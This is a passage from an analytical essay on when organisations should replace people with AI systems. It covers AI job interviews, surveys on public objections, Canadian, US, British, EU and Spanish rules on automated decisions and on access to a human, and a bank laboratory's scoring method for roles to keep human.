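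An experiment at one firm also cannot show what happens once every employer uses AI interviews. Applicants in this market often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so some of PSG's extra starters might otherwise have worked for a rival, and that part of the gain would vanish if the rivals bought the same system. Employers are tempted to hold more interviews when each costs them only a dollar or two, but each still takes about ten minutes of the applicant's time, and more than nine in ten of PSG's applicants received no offer. Consistency could also do harm. An applicant misjudged by one recruiter may do better with the next, but if most employers use the same voice agent, an applicant whose accent it mishears could fail with all of them.

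### Objections that fade and objections that stay

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked more broadly which jobs Americans would let machines do and whether better machines would change their minds. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 adults each rated a sample from 940 occupations, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Friis and Riley also built a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

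The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. Objections to automating the additional 28% were about performance, so they resemble complaints about a fault that a better machine would fix. People opposed automating another 12% on principle. They remained doubtful about the other 30% or so without finding automation repugnant, and *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives bakers and nuclear reactor operators as examples of jobs that people were reluctant to hand over. Support for AI that only assists a person was 94% even with current technology.

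The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores from both ends of the scale. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and administrative law judges, who decide disputes with government agencies, 5.62. Switchboard operators scored 2.52 and file clerks 2.17. The scores come from 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation. If individual answers typically differ from the average by two points, a score based on 25 of them could be off by 0.8 either way, so which occupations score very high or very low is more certain than the order of those in the middle.

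Respondents were also giving opinions about other people's jobs. The survey did not ask how they would feel about a machine doing their own, and Riley expects some of them to be less comfortable when that happens. Repugnance at automating a job is also different from the loss that automating it causes. Many people might dislike the idea of an automated funeral director even if a grieving family was quite satisfied with one, or accept the idea even if the family was not.

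A recruiter both interviews applicants and decides whether to hire them, but PSG automated only the interviews. Rating whole occupations hides this distinction. People could reasonably accept being interviewed by a machine but object to being rejected by one. That may explain part of the gap between PSG's 78% and a British YouGov poll, reported in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, in which 64% rejected the use of AI to filter job applications.

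### Applicants who walk away

In 5% of the AI interviews with a transcript, the applicant ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI. In another 7% the system crashed, an ordinary fault that has probably become rarer since. At the human group's offer rate, the 50 applicants in every 1,000 who refused would have received about four offers. The AI group's lead of ten offers per 1,000 already accounts for any such losses, but that does not help the people who hung up. Because these applicants say what they object to, an employer can at least identify them and pass them to a recruiter.

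Reports from 2026 suggest that more people quit AI interviews elsewhere. In Germany, 42% of job seekers say they have dropped out of a hiring process because of an AI interview, according to *42 procent hoppar av när AI:n håller i jobbintervjun* (Colliander, 2026). That figure counts people who have ever quit, not the share who quit each interview. If applicants quit one AI interview in 20 at random, someone who had faced 11 would have a 43% chance of having quit at least once. Few German applicants can have faced 11, so the rate per interview is probably higher there. The German systems also differ from PSG's, since an on-screen avatar both asks the questions and assesses the answers.

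Human review seems to matter to applicants. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports that Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 2,832 job seekers and found they would accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules. PSG had a person review each interview and told applicants so. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,919 people judged invented hiring processes where either the AI decided alone or a person had the final say. The average intention to withdraw was 2.5 on a five-point scale, slightly below the middle, and it was higher among people who thought the employer had no right to decide in that way. The experiment measured intentions, and people who need a job may put up with a process they resent.

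Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a similar field experiment to PSG's in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They studied AI assessment and interviews in which applicants submit their answers online without speaking to anyone. They found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's. This result favours using AI to assess applicants, which PSG did not test.

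PSG assigned its interviewers after people had applied, so the experiment could not detect anyone who would have been put off applying by the prospect of an AI interview. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reports that people who already have jobs are avoiding employers that use them. These people can be choosy, and they may be the applicants an employer most wants. PSG could measure the effect by stating in a random half of its job adverts that an AI will conduct the interview, then comparing how many people apply to each half and how well they score on the test.

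## What official purchasing and assessment rules ask

PSG chose to tell applicants that they were talking to an AI and that a person would make the decision. Government departments in several countries must follow official rules on what to consider before software makes or supports a decision. Some of these rules concern procurement, the process of specifying, comparing and buying goods or services. Others apply to any system, bought or built. The rules cover several of the values missing from the earlier cases, including explanation, appeal and staff training. But most apply only to decisions, and much of what people lose when a machine replaces a person happens in conversations where no decision is made.

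### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has the most detailed rules. Since April 2020, its federal departments have had to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. These are decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they qualify for a benefit.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final result. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about the steps the department takes to reduce that risk, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk (62 of the 77) has its risk score cut by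 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

The level then determines what the department must do. The requirements below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since revised the directive, but peer review and human involvement still depend on the level.

| Level | Share of points | Who may make the decision | Expert review | Who approves the system |
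|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system alone | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | The system alone | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision | At least one expert | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

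The questionnaire asks whether the task should be automated. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* dates the questions about reasons for automation to a review in 2022–23. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the full list of questions. One asks whether the department considered non-automated processes and, if so, why it preferred automation. Another asks what trade-offs it considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives.

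A third question is what would happen if the department did not deploy the system. The listed answers are that the service could not run, or would be slow, too expensive, of lower quality or short of its targets. A department that thinks nothing much would happen has to write that under "Other". There is no matching question about what clients would lose if the system went ahead, though the section on impacts covers part of this. No answer stops a project, and even at Level IV a department can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves.

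### A benefits line, question by question

If a Canadian benefits office wanted to replace its telephone staff with a voice agent like PSG's, what the agent does would determine whether the office had to fill in the questionnaire.

An office probably doesn't have to assess an agent that only answers questions, such as when a payment will arrive or which form to use. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites, along with anything else that does not affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Yet callers get most of their contact with a person when they ask such questions. A caller who rings about a late payment may mention that her husband has died, and a good clerk will tell her about a survivor's benefit she has never heard of. The office can stop doing this hidden task without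 an assessment because it involves no decision about her.

The guide also excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set by law. That seems sensible for an age limit, but Robodebt's designers could have described income averaging as a calculation. On a fair reading, the guide would have covered the scheme because averaging replaced an officer's judgement about whether the evidence was good enough, though someone in the department would have had to read it that way.

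Suppose the voice agent also takes reports of changed circumstances, such as a new job, and recommends a new benefit rate to an officer. This partly automates a decision, so the office must complete the assessment. A real assessment, PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, shows roughly how many points the voice agent would score. It covers an AI assistant that helps staff at Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, clear a backlog of pay cases. The assistant scored 54 for risk, which the 15% deduction reduced to 46, placing it at Level II.

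The table changes the answers that would differ for the voice agent. PSPC used an older version of the form, so its points are only a guide to today's. The three points for each "yes" on staff, disability, secrecy and explanation are an assumption based on the scores for PSPC's other "yes" answers about risk. The points for "high" effects and the single point for the type of decision are also assumptions.

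| Question | Pay assistant | Voice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Major impact on staff numbers or roles | No: 0 | Yes: 3 |
| Barriers for people with disabilities | No: 0 | Yes: 3 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Little: 1 | High: 3 |
| Effect on health and well-being | Moderate: 2 | High: 3 |
| Effect on economic interests | Little: 1 | High: 3 |
| How long the effects last | Brief: 1 | Months: 2 |
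| Type of decision | Not scored | Social assistance: 1 |
| Algorithm is a trade secret and hard to explain | No to both: 0 | Yes to both: 6 |
| System analyses images and videos | Yes: 4 | No: 0 |
| All other answers | 45 | 45 |
| **Total** | **54** | **69** |

A score of 69 out of 169 is 41%, which is Level II. The first four rows bear most directly on losing human contact. If the office gave the mildest answer to all four, the total would fall to 59, or 35%. If it rated the effects on dignity and well-being "very high", the total would rise to 71, or 42%. All three scores are Level II, with or without the deduction, so the office's opinion about the loss of human contact doesn't change what it has to do.

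The reason is how the questions are weighted. A single question covers dignity, equality, privacy and autonomy, and answering "very high impact" instead of "little to no impact" probably adds three points. In PSPC's assessment, using data from several sources added four points, as did links with other computer systems and input from a device connected to the internet or the telephone. Questions about data accounted for 31 of the 54 points. That makes sense for a tool meant to catch leaks of personal information and biased data, but connecting an agent to the phone network can add as many points as the worst possible effect on the callers' dignity.

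The scoring can also count a benefit as a risk. PSPC rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because its assistant would relieve staff of dull copying and make their jobs more satisfying. This rating added two points to the risk score.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to an assessment question, so not knowing counts in their favour. A benefits office that had never recorded why people ring could honestly say that it did not know how automation would affect callers, and it would get a lower score than an office that had found out. Organisations do sometimes lack this kind of information, as when English train companies could not tell MPs who was still buying tickets at the counter.

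At Level II, the office would need to have an expert review the system, analyse its effects on different groups, tell callers that it was using automation, and give a meaningful explanation whenever it refused a benefit. Staff would need documentation on how the system works. Under the 2023 text, the agent could change benefits without an officer. Level II does not entitle callers to speak to a person. Level III would require a person to make the final decision, but that person would not have to talk to anyone.

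The questionnaire is more useful on system failures. It asks whether a non-automated alternative would be available during a long outage. An office that has dismissed its telephone staff can't easily provide one. But the 2023 directive requires continuity plans only at Levels III and IV.

Other questions ask whether the office consulted the clients most affected, those who would be harmed, and the unions. PSPC, still at the design stage, planned to involve unions. The consultation questions are together worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so an office could consult nobody, score 67 and still get its deduction.

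The assessment's main benefit may therefore be that it makes departments publish written answers. PSPC had to state that it had planned no process for challenging a decision, and it scored no points for that answer. Journalists and union officials can quote the answer. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials deleted the references to averaging from a description that the public never saw.

Departments have been able to stay at the low end of the assessment's scale. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that ranks unemployment insurance cases for recalculation shows a score of 30, which is Level I. Officials wanted to reduce a backlog and cut costs, and an officer still handled each case, so a low score may be fair. Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024) reports that Treasury Board staff have kept adjusting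 the criteria and the scoring, and call the assessment a work in progress. In November 2024 they proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which a person overruled the system, and that recourse be "timely, effective, and easy to access" (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). A record of complaints would at least show the office what callers thought of the voice agent after launch.

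### The American, British and European rules

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The stricter requirements in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also train the people who operate it, keep them able to intervene, seek feedback from users and the public, and offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

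The previous memorandum, M-24-10, issued in 2024, also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of the AI and deal with a human instead. M-25-21 kept human review of decisions but dropped the opt-out, which was the part that would have helped a caller who wanted to talk to a person.

M-25-22 is mostly about value for money. Agencies should describe the result they want, avoid depending on one supplier and keep control of their data. These are good criteria for buying a voice agent, but they apply after an agency has decided to buy one.

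British government guidance is better on whether to use AI at all. One of the ten principles in the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) is to use the right tool for the job, and the playbook warns that AI is not always the best choice. It also calls for meaningful human control at the right stages and for staff with the necessary skills. But the playbook is advice, and project teams choose how far to follow it. Ministers have already announced £45 billion of savings, so a team has little incentive to conclude that a telephone line should stay as it is.

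Britain also has a binding requirement for central government, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments must publish a record of each tool that has a significant influence on decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. The second condition covers a voice agent that only answers questions. The record has fields for the previous process and the alternatives considered, and a department that completed them honestly would have to mention its telephone staff. But departments complete the record for tools they are already trying out or using, and nobody scores it or sets a pass mark.

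The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe:

- how and how often they will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it might harm them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

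They then notify a national regulator. The Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. None of these requirements covers whether a person should keep doing the task.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone them to December 2027 at the latest. A voice agent that only answers questions would not need the assessment on either date, but its operator would have to make clear to callers that they were talking to a machine.

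| | When it applies | Is automating at all in question? | Values named | A voice agent that only answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Start of design, then before launch | Yes, but no answer stops a project | Explanation, challenge, consultation, training, dignity | Probably outside |
| United States | Before use | Indirectly, through the expected benefit | Appeal, human review, public feedback, training | Usually outside the strict rules |
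| Britain | Planning (advice), then a published record | Yes, as advice | Human control, skills, review | Record required in central government |
| European Union | Before first use | No | Oversight, complaint, explanation | Only has to identify itself as AI |

All four include institutional values, such as an appeal or a person who can answer for the result, more often than relational ones. This is understandable because an official can check whether an appeals process exists but can't easily check whether callers feel that someone has listened to them. Canada's question about dignity comes closest to covering relational values, but it carries little weight. A department can therefore comply fully with these rules without knowing anything about what its callers valued.

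### Purchases that bypass review

A rule has no effect on a purchase that never reaches the people who apply it. Nari Johnson, Elise Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities to study how this happens in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. The cities mostly buy their AI instead of building it, under procedures that lawmakers designed decades ago for other goods. Those procedures determine which tools a city gets and who has a say in them.

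Cities usually vet purchases through a formal invitation to bid, in which they publish their requirements and compare offers. Staff can add questions about accuracy, bias or appeals to the invitation. But cities get much of their AI without one. A department may buy something cheap enough to need no competition, accept a free trial, or use a contract another government has already negotiated. A supplier may also add an AI feature to software the city already has.

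A city could easily automate its benefits phone line without a business case. Suppose it has rented its telephone system for years, and the supplier offers a voice agent as an upgrade for $9,000 a year. If the city requires competitive bids only above $50,000, a manager can approve the upgrade alone. Over the next few months, fewer calls reach staff and the city leaves vacancies unfilled. It has then replaced its telephone staff before anybody asks whether it should.

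In this example, price is a poor guide to the stakes because a voice agent costs so little compared with the people it replaces. A rule based on price would cover a fleet of lorries but miss the telephone line. A better trigger would be the number of people who will deal with the system or the number of jobs that depend on it, both of which a manager knows before signing the contract.

Suppliers also have some control over what a city can learn. City employees described difficulty getting information from them, and a small city that wants a popular product has little leverage. Cities can respond by asking together. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies, publishes a standard fact sheet on which suppliers describe how their system works and how they tested it. The answers help a city judge accuracy and bias, but a supplier can't know that the city's clerks tell widows about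 benefits, so the city has to find that out itself.

Interviews with 19 people in the United States cannot show how common these routes are, or whether other countries have the same problem. Canada's directive avoids part of the problem because it applies to systems whatever they cost and however a department acquires them. It also treats a significantly changed system as a new one, so a system upgraded to assess callers would need an assessment. But the directive covers only about 97 federal institutions, and the tax agency is not among them.

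### Rules that guarantee a person

Some laws guarantee access to a person regardless of what automation would save. Spain's customer-service law, passed in December 2025, applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications. They may not rely on automated answering alone, and a customer who asks for a person must get one. They should also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply.

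The most important difference from Canada's approach is that a Spanish electricity company can't make up for a lack of human agents with excellent software. In Canada's points system, a good score for data security can make up for a bad one on dignity, much as a large enough saving could outweigh worse service under the railway's "and/or" test. Nobody has to prove that a particular Spanish customer needs a human agent, so customers don't have to explain a disability or a bereavement to a machine to reach one.

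The law guarantees access, though, but not the quality of service. A company could comply by using a few poorly trained agents who read from templates, as Siemiatkowski complained that Klarna's suppliers did. The law also applies only to companies, so it would not protect people who ring a benefits office.

Narrower rights exist elsewhere. From June 2026, an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance lets consumers ask for a person when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, before they sign a contract and in some cases afterwards. California lets consumers opt out of certain automated decisions, appeal against significant ones and ask for human review, according to Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*. As with most such rights, California's right to human review applies once a decision has been made.

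Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* explains that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to use software alone to make significant decisions about people. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, published a draft assessment of its new guidance on automated decisions in March 2026 (*Update to automated decision making guidance*, 2026). The government argues that the old restrictions prevented useful automation, and a person who waits six weeks for an official to approve what a program could approve in a second does have reason to complain.

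### What the rules cost

Managers object that assessments are slow and expensive and delay improvements that the public wants. The objection is strongest for small projects. Suppose the questionnaire, legal advice and expert review cost an office £30,000 in staff time and fees. For a tool that handles 100,000 calls and saves several pounds on each, that is 30p a call. For a tool that handles 500 cases, it is £60 a case, and the office would probably give up on it. Canada requires less at lower impact levels, but an office still has to complete all the questions to learn its level. A shorter form for small tools would help.

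A guarantee of a human agent costs more, because the office has to go on paying people. The figures in the first section's example put a call at £6 with a person and £0.50 with a machine. If every caller starts with the machine and a share *s* then asks for a person, the saving is:

saving per call = £5.50 − *s* × £6

If one caller in five asks for a person, the office still saves £4.30 a call, and the saving disappears only when about 92% ask. These figures are too optimistic, because a small team needs enough staff for busy hours, and some of them are idle in quiet ones. If idle time doubles the cost of a human call to £12, the office saves £3.10 a call when one caller in five asks for a person, and the saving disappears at 46%.

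A guarantee that callers can reach a person costs little when few people use it, and heavy use tells the office something it could not have learned from the assessment forms. A high share of callers asking for a person does not prove that they value human contact, since they may only be avoiding a bad machine. The office can check by improving the machine and seeing whether the share falls. If callers still ask for a person once the machine is accurate, automation causes a loss that better software does not remove.

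The public also bears the cost of human agents, because money spent on them can't go to faster payments or higher benefits. Requiring every caller to go through a person would also serve many people badly, since 78% of PSG's applicants chose the machine when given the option. A right to ask for a person leaves the choice with the caller, but an office can weaken it by hiding the option deep in a menu or making callers wait an hour. Spain's three-minute standard is expensive, but without something like it a company could offer the right while making sure that hardly anybody benefits from it.

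## A bank laboratory's method for scoring trust and know-how

Canada's questionnaire gives a caller's dignity a few points out of 169, too few to change what a department has to do. In *When Not to Automate* (July 2026), Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica of the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, propose a stricter test. Under this test, a bank has to leave a person in charge of a job if it would lose too much know-how or trust by automating it. The researchers present the test as research and say that its settings are not official Santander policy.

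### Five gates and a total

An analyst describes a role by filling in a form with 40 fields, 29 of which go into fixed formulas. The formulas produce four risk scores from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk in automating. The role goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails.

| Gate | What the analyst scores | To pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Saving as a share of the present cost | At least 15% | A person keeps the work |
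| 2. Know-how | Knowledge the organisation would lose | Below 0.70 | A person keeps the work |
| 3. Resilience | How badly it would cope with a failure | Below 0.70 | A person keeps the work |
| 4. Regulation | Exposure to rules that require human oversight | Below 0.70 | The machine does the work and a person supervises |
| 5. Trust | Harm to customer relations, reputation and staff | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
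| Total | Weighted average of the four risk scores | Below 0.60 | The machine does the work and a person supervises |

A role that passes every gate and the total check is automated and reviewed every quarter. The total check is meant for roles with several moderate risks. A role that scores 0.65 on all four measures passes every gate, but its total is also 0.65, so a person has to supervise.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try the test on four invented profiles of back-office jobs. A machine could do each job at half the cost, so a comparison of costs alone would favour automating all four. The test gives the machine only invoice entry, which has a total score of 0.10. Senior architects who approve major designs keep their work because it scores 0.80 for know-how. Staff who sort production incidents also keep theirs, which scores 0.82 for resilience because nobody could step in if the system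 failed and the company can tolerate only an hour's downtime. The coaching of managers scores 0.83 for trust, so a person goes on doing it with AI's help.

The know-how score puts a figure on the tacit knowledge that Ford lost with its engineers:

know-how score = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is how much of the job's judgement somebody could write down. Irreversibility depends on the experience and training a replacement would need, and criticality depends on the damage a mistake would do. In one worked example, a job needs five years' experience and a lot of expert judgement, and errors are serious. It scores 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.56, which passes.

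The analyst rates how well the organisation has documented the job, from 1 to 5, and this is where Ford went wrong. If a manager thinks the documents are complete and answers 5, but the correct rating is 2, the score drops by 0.08. That would not have changed the result for the architects, but it could for a role scoring just above 0.70.

### Scoring a branch adviser and a call centre

The trust score has three parts:

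trust score = 0.35 × relational + 0.35 × legitimacy + 0.30 × labour

The relational part combines the type of contact (0 for none, 0.5 for telephone, 1 for in person) with whether customers expect a person. Legitimacy combines the role's effect on the brand, rated from 1 to 5, with whether the public sees it. Labour combines the effect on team morale, rated from 1 to 5, with the number of people in the role, capped at 50.

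Rodríguez Arias and colleagues score the example of an adviser in a bank branch. The adviser meets customers in person, customers expect this, the brand rating is 5 and the role is publicly visible, so the relational and legitimacy parts both reach their maximum of 1. There are 30 such advisers and the morale rating is 4, so the labour part is 0.67. The trust score is 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.90. This fails the gate, so AI assists the adviser, who makes the decisions.

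One example is a call-centre team of 45, the number of posts Commonwealth Bank tried to cut. Customers ring and expect a person, the brand and morale ratings are both 3, and the public doesn't see the team. Each part needs rescaling because the answers can't produce the full range from 0 to 1. The relational figure, for example, can only fall between 0.08 and 0.92, so a raw 0.62 becomes (0.62 − 0.08) ÷ (0.92 − 0.08) = 0.64.

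| Part | Raw figure | Possible range | Rescaled | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 | 0.08–0.92 | 0.64 | 0.225 |
| Legitimacy | 0.6 × 3/5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 | 0.20–0.92 | 0.33 | 0.117 |
| Labour | 0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 45/50 = 0.75 | 0.10–1.00 | 0.72 | 0.217 |
| **Trust score** | | | | **0.56** |

The team passes the gate. If it also scored 0.50 on each of the other risks, its total would be 0.51, and the bank could automate the whole line with nobody in charge of it.

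### How much each answer matters

Changing the answers one or two at a time shows what the formula rewards:

| Change to the call-centre team | Trust score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Callers do not expect a person | 0.46 |
| 15 staff instead of 45 | 0.46 |
| Brand rating of 4 instead of 3 | 0.62 |
| The analyst counts the team as publicly visible | 0.68 |
| Staff meet customers in person instead of by telephone | 0.68 |
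| Publicly visible, with a brand rating of 4 | 0.73 |

Callers' expectation of a person counts for 0.10, the same as 30 members of staff. Whether the public sees the team counts for slightly more than either. That question is hard to answer for a call centre, because thousands of customers deal with it but never see it. An analyst who answers yes and rates the brand 4 keeps a person in charge of the calls.

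The formula's use of head count lowers the scores of small teams. Suppose the bank has a separate line for bereaved customers, with five staff but otherwise the same answers as general enquiries. It scores 0.43, so the formula treats it as safer to automate than general enquiries. The same problem affects the manager coaches in the paper's own example. If there were five of them instead of 50, their score would drop from 0.83 to 0.68. The coaching would then pass all the gates and be automated, although each conversation would be as valuable as before.

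The form also has no field for why customers get in touch. A guard who checks passes at a door scores 1 because the contact is in person, while someone who helps a widow close her husband's account by phone scores 0.5. People may also expect to deal with a human without wanting to. Most of PSG's applicants presumably expected a human recruiter, yet most of those given the choice picked the AI.

### Whose loss the score measures

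Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that the laboratory's staff set the weights and pass marks by expert consensus in early 2026. The staff did not fit them to data on what happened after real automation. In the total, know-how and regulation have a weight of 0.30 each, resilience 0.25 and trust only 0.15. The researchers justify the low weight for trust by arguing that a bank can rebuild it within three to five years and that the regulation score already covers part of it. Since the relational part is 35% of the trust score, the customer's contact with a person accounts for about 5% of the total.

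Even that 5% represents a risk to the bank. The paper describes trust as capital that a financial institution depends on, and the analyst scores how much automation might reduce it. Compared with a customer who would take her savings elsewhere, one who can't move her mortgage and spends three evenings arguing with a machine about it may lose more but threaten that capital less. Klarna's customers were in a similar position during a billing dispute.

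The order of the gates can also give customers the weaker protection. Suppose the branch adviser approves loans in Britain, where loan approval scores 0.85 for regulation in the paper's example. The role fails gate 4, so the machine makes the decisions while a person supervises. The analyst never gets to gate 5, where the score of 0.90 would have left the decision with the adviser. Taking the stricter of the two results would solve this.

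One of the resilience questions seems to be scored backwards. The analyst enters 0.2 if the people in a role detect new kinds of threat today and 0.8 if they do not, and a higher figure means that replacing them is riskier. A fraud team that spots new scams would therefore look safer to automate than one that never does. This is probably a mistake, because the paper argues that people are valuable precisely when something unfamiliar happens, but it is a serious one. Changing the answer from "no" to "yes" lowers the resilience score by 0.17. If the incident team's 0.82 assumes that its members spot no new threats, answering "yes" would lower it to 0.65, and the team would lose its protection from automation.

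Some of the method's features are better than anything in the official rules. Once a role has met the 15% minimum, no saving can make up for a failed gate, whereas the railway's "and/or" test allowed a saving to outweigh worse service. The method also warns the bank when machines do at least 80% of a whole process, measured by working time, unless the law requires a person at one of the steps. A bank that automates four of five equal steps in a loan application can't avoid the warning by voluntarily adding someone to glance at the fifth.

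But a pass mark does not compare the loss with the saving. A role with a trust score of 0.69 and a saving of 15% passes, while one with 0.71 and a saving of 90% does not. The break-even value does make the comparison. If the call-centre team costs £1.6 million a year and answers 500,000 calls, each call costs £3.20. If a machine costs 50p a call, the bank has to judge whether the average caller loses more than the £2.70 saved. The score of 0.56 does not help with this, because it does not measure an amount of anything.

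### The dispute over giving such values a number

In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) define commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric, and they analyse it as a form of power. The trust formula does this to the call centre. Its weights make a caller's wish to speak to a person equal to 30 jobs, even if nobody at the laboratory ever thought of it that way, and neither callers nor call-centre staff had a say in the weights.

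In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) separates the reasons people give for refusing such numbers. Sometimes officials lack facts that better research could help supply, and sometimes they doubt that the price people would pay is the right measure. Sunstein imagines that wheelchair users would pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. Nobody thinks the government should charge them for it, and the $200 may be a poor measure of how much access improves their lives. Likewise, a pensioner who would pay 50p to speak to somebody at the bank may need it more than a rich customer who would pay £5. The deepest objection is that dignity differs in kind from money, so no sum is equivalent to it.

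Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, accepts that these goods differ in kind. But a government that chooses between spending $1 million and $20 million on access is making a trade-off, whether or not it writes down a value. Likewise, a bank that closes its telephone line to save £2.70 a call has decided that talking to a person is worth less than that.

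Supporters of scoring go further and argue that a value without a number counts as zero. In January 2026, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on gas turbines without putting a dollar value on the illness and deaths that cleaner air would prevent. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency said that its old estimates had implied too much certainty. The firm also quotes a New York Times headline that the agency had valued human life at "Zero Dollars". The agency still estimated what the rule would cost companies. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, published by the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, objects that this tilts the analysis towards weaker rules. It adds that the costs are also uncertain, and that the agency gave that uncertainty six lines.

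The agency replied, in a statement printed by The Republic, that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". That can be true. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars at a cost of at least $546 million, although its main estimates put the benefits it could price at $396 million at most. It went ahead because the cameras would make parking easier and protect small children, who were sometimes hit by their own parents' cars. Officials can therefore act on a benefit they haven't priced, but somebody with authority has to argue for it against a figure. Avanti had no count of its ticket clerks' conversations to weigh against falling sales.

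In 2010, the US Justice Department used numbers to assess new rules without pricing dignity directly. It was deciding whether to require more space beside toilets, so that wheelchair users could move across from the side without help. For single toilet rooms with doors that open outwards, the costs exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million a year. Wheelchair users and others who needed the space would use those rooms 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if they valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under five cents a visit. For rooms with doors that open inwards, the shortfall was $19.14 million and the number of visits only 8.7 million, which raised the figure to $2.20. Few people would dispute the five cents, and although the $2.20 is open to argument, it gives both sides a specific amount to debate.

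Scores can also change the people subject to them. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder look back on their study of law schools after a magazine began to rank them. Deans complained that a single number had replaced everything they knew about their schools, but they felt they had to pursue it. Some staff lost their jobs over poor figures, and people who were good at managing figures took over.

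A bank's internal score would have less influence because no applicants or rival schools are watching it, but the temptation to manipulate it is similar. A manager who wants to keep the call-centre team can rate its effect on the brand at 4 and call it publicly visible, while one who wants the saving can leave both answers unchanged. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognise that a bank could use the method to make cost-cutting look officially justified, and they require a named person to sign every change to the weights and pass marks. That makes the formula harder to manipulate. An auditor can also look up the manager's rating of 3 for brand impact, but can't tell from the record whether the manager gave it honestly.

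### Another rubric, and the trials so far

Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built a comparable method two years earlier. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) lists its 18 criteria, including how complex and variable a task is, whether mistakes would be serious, whether workers need to keep the skill and whether they find the work meaningful. Each answer scores 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved and 4 if it favours close collaboration between person and machine. Weights of up to 3 make some answers count for more.

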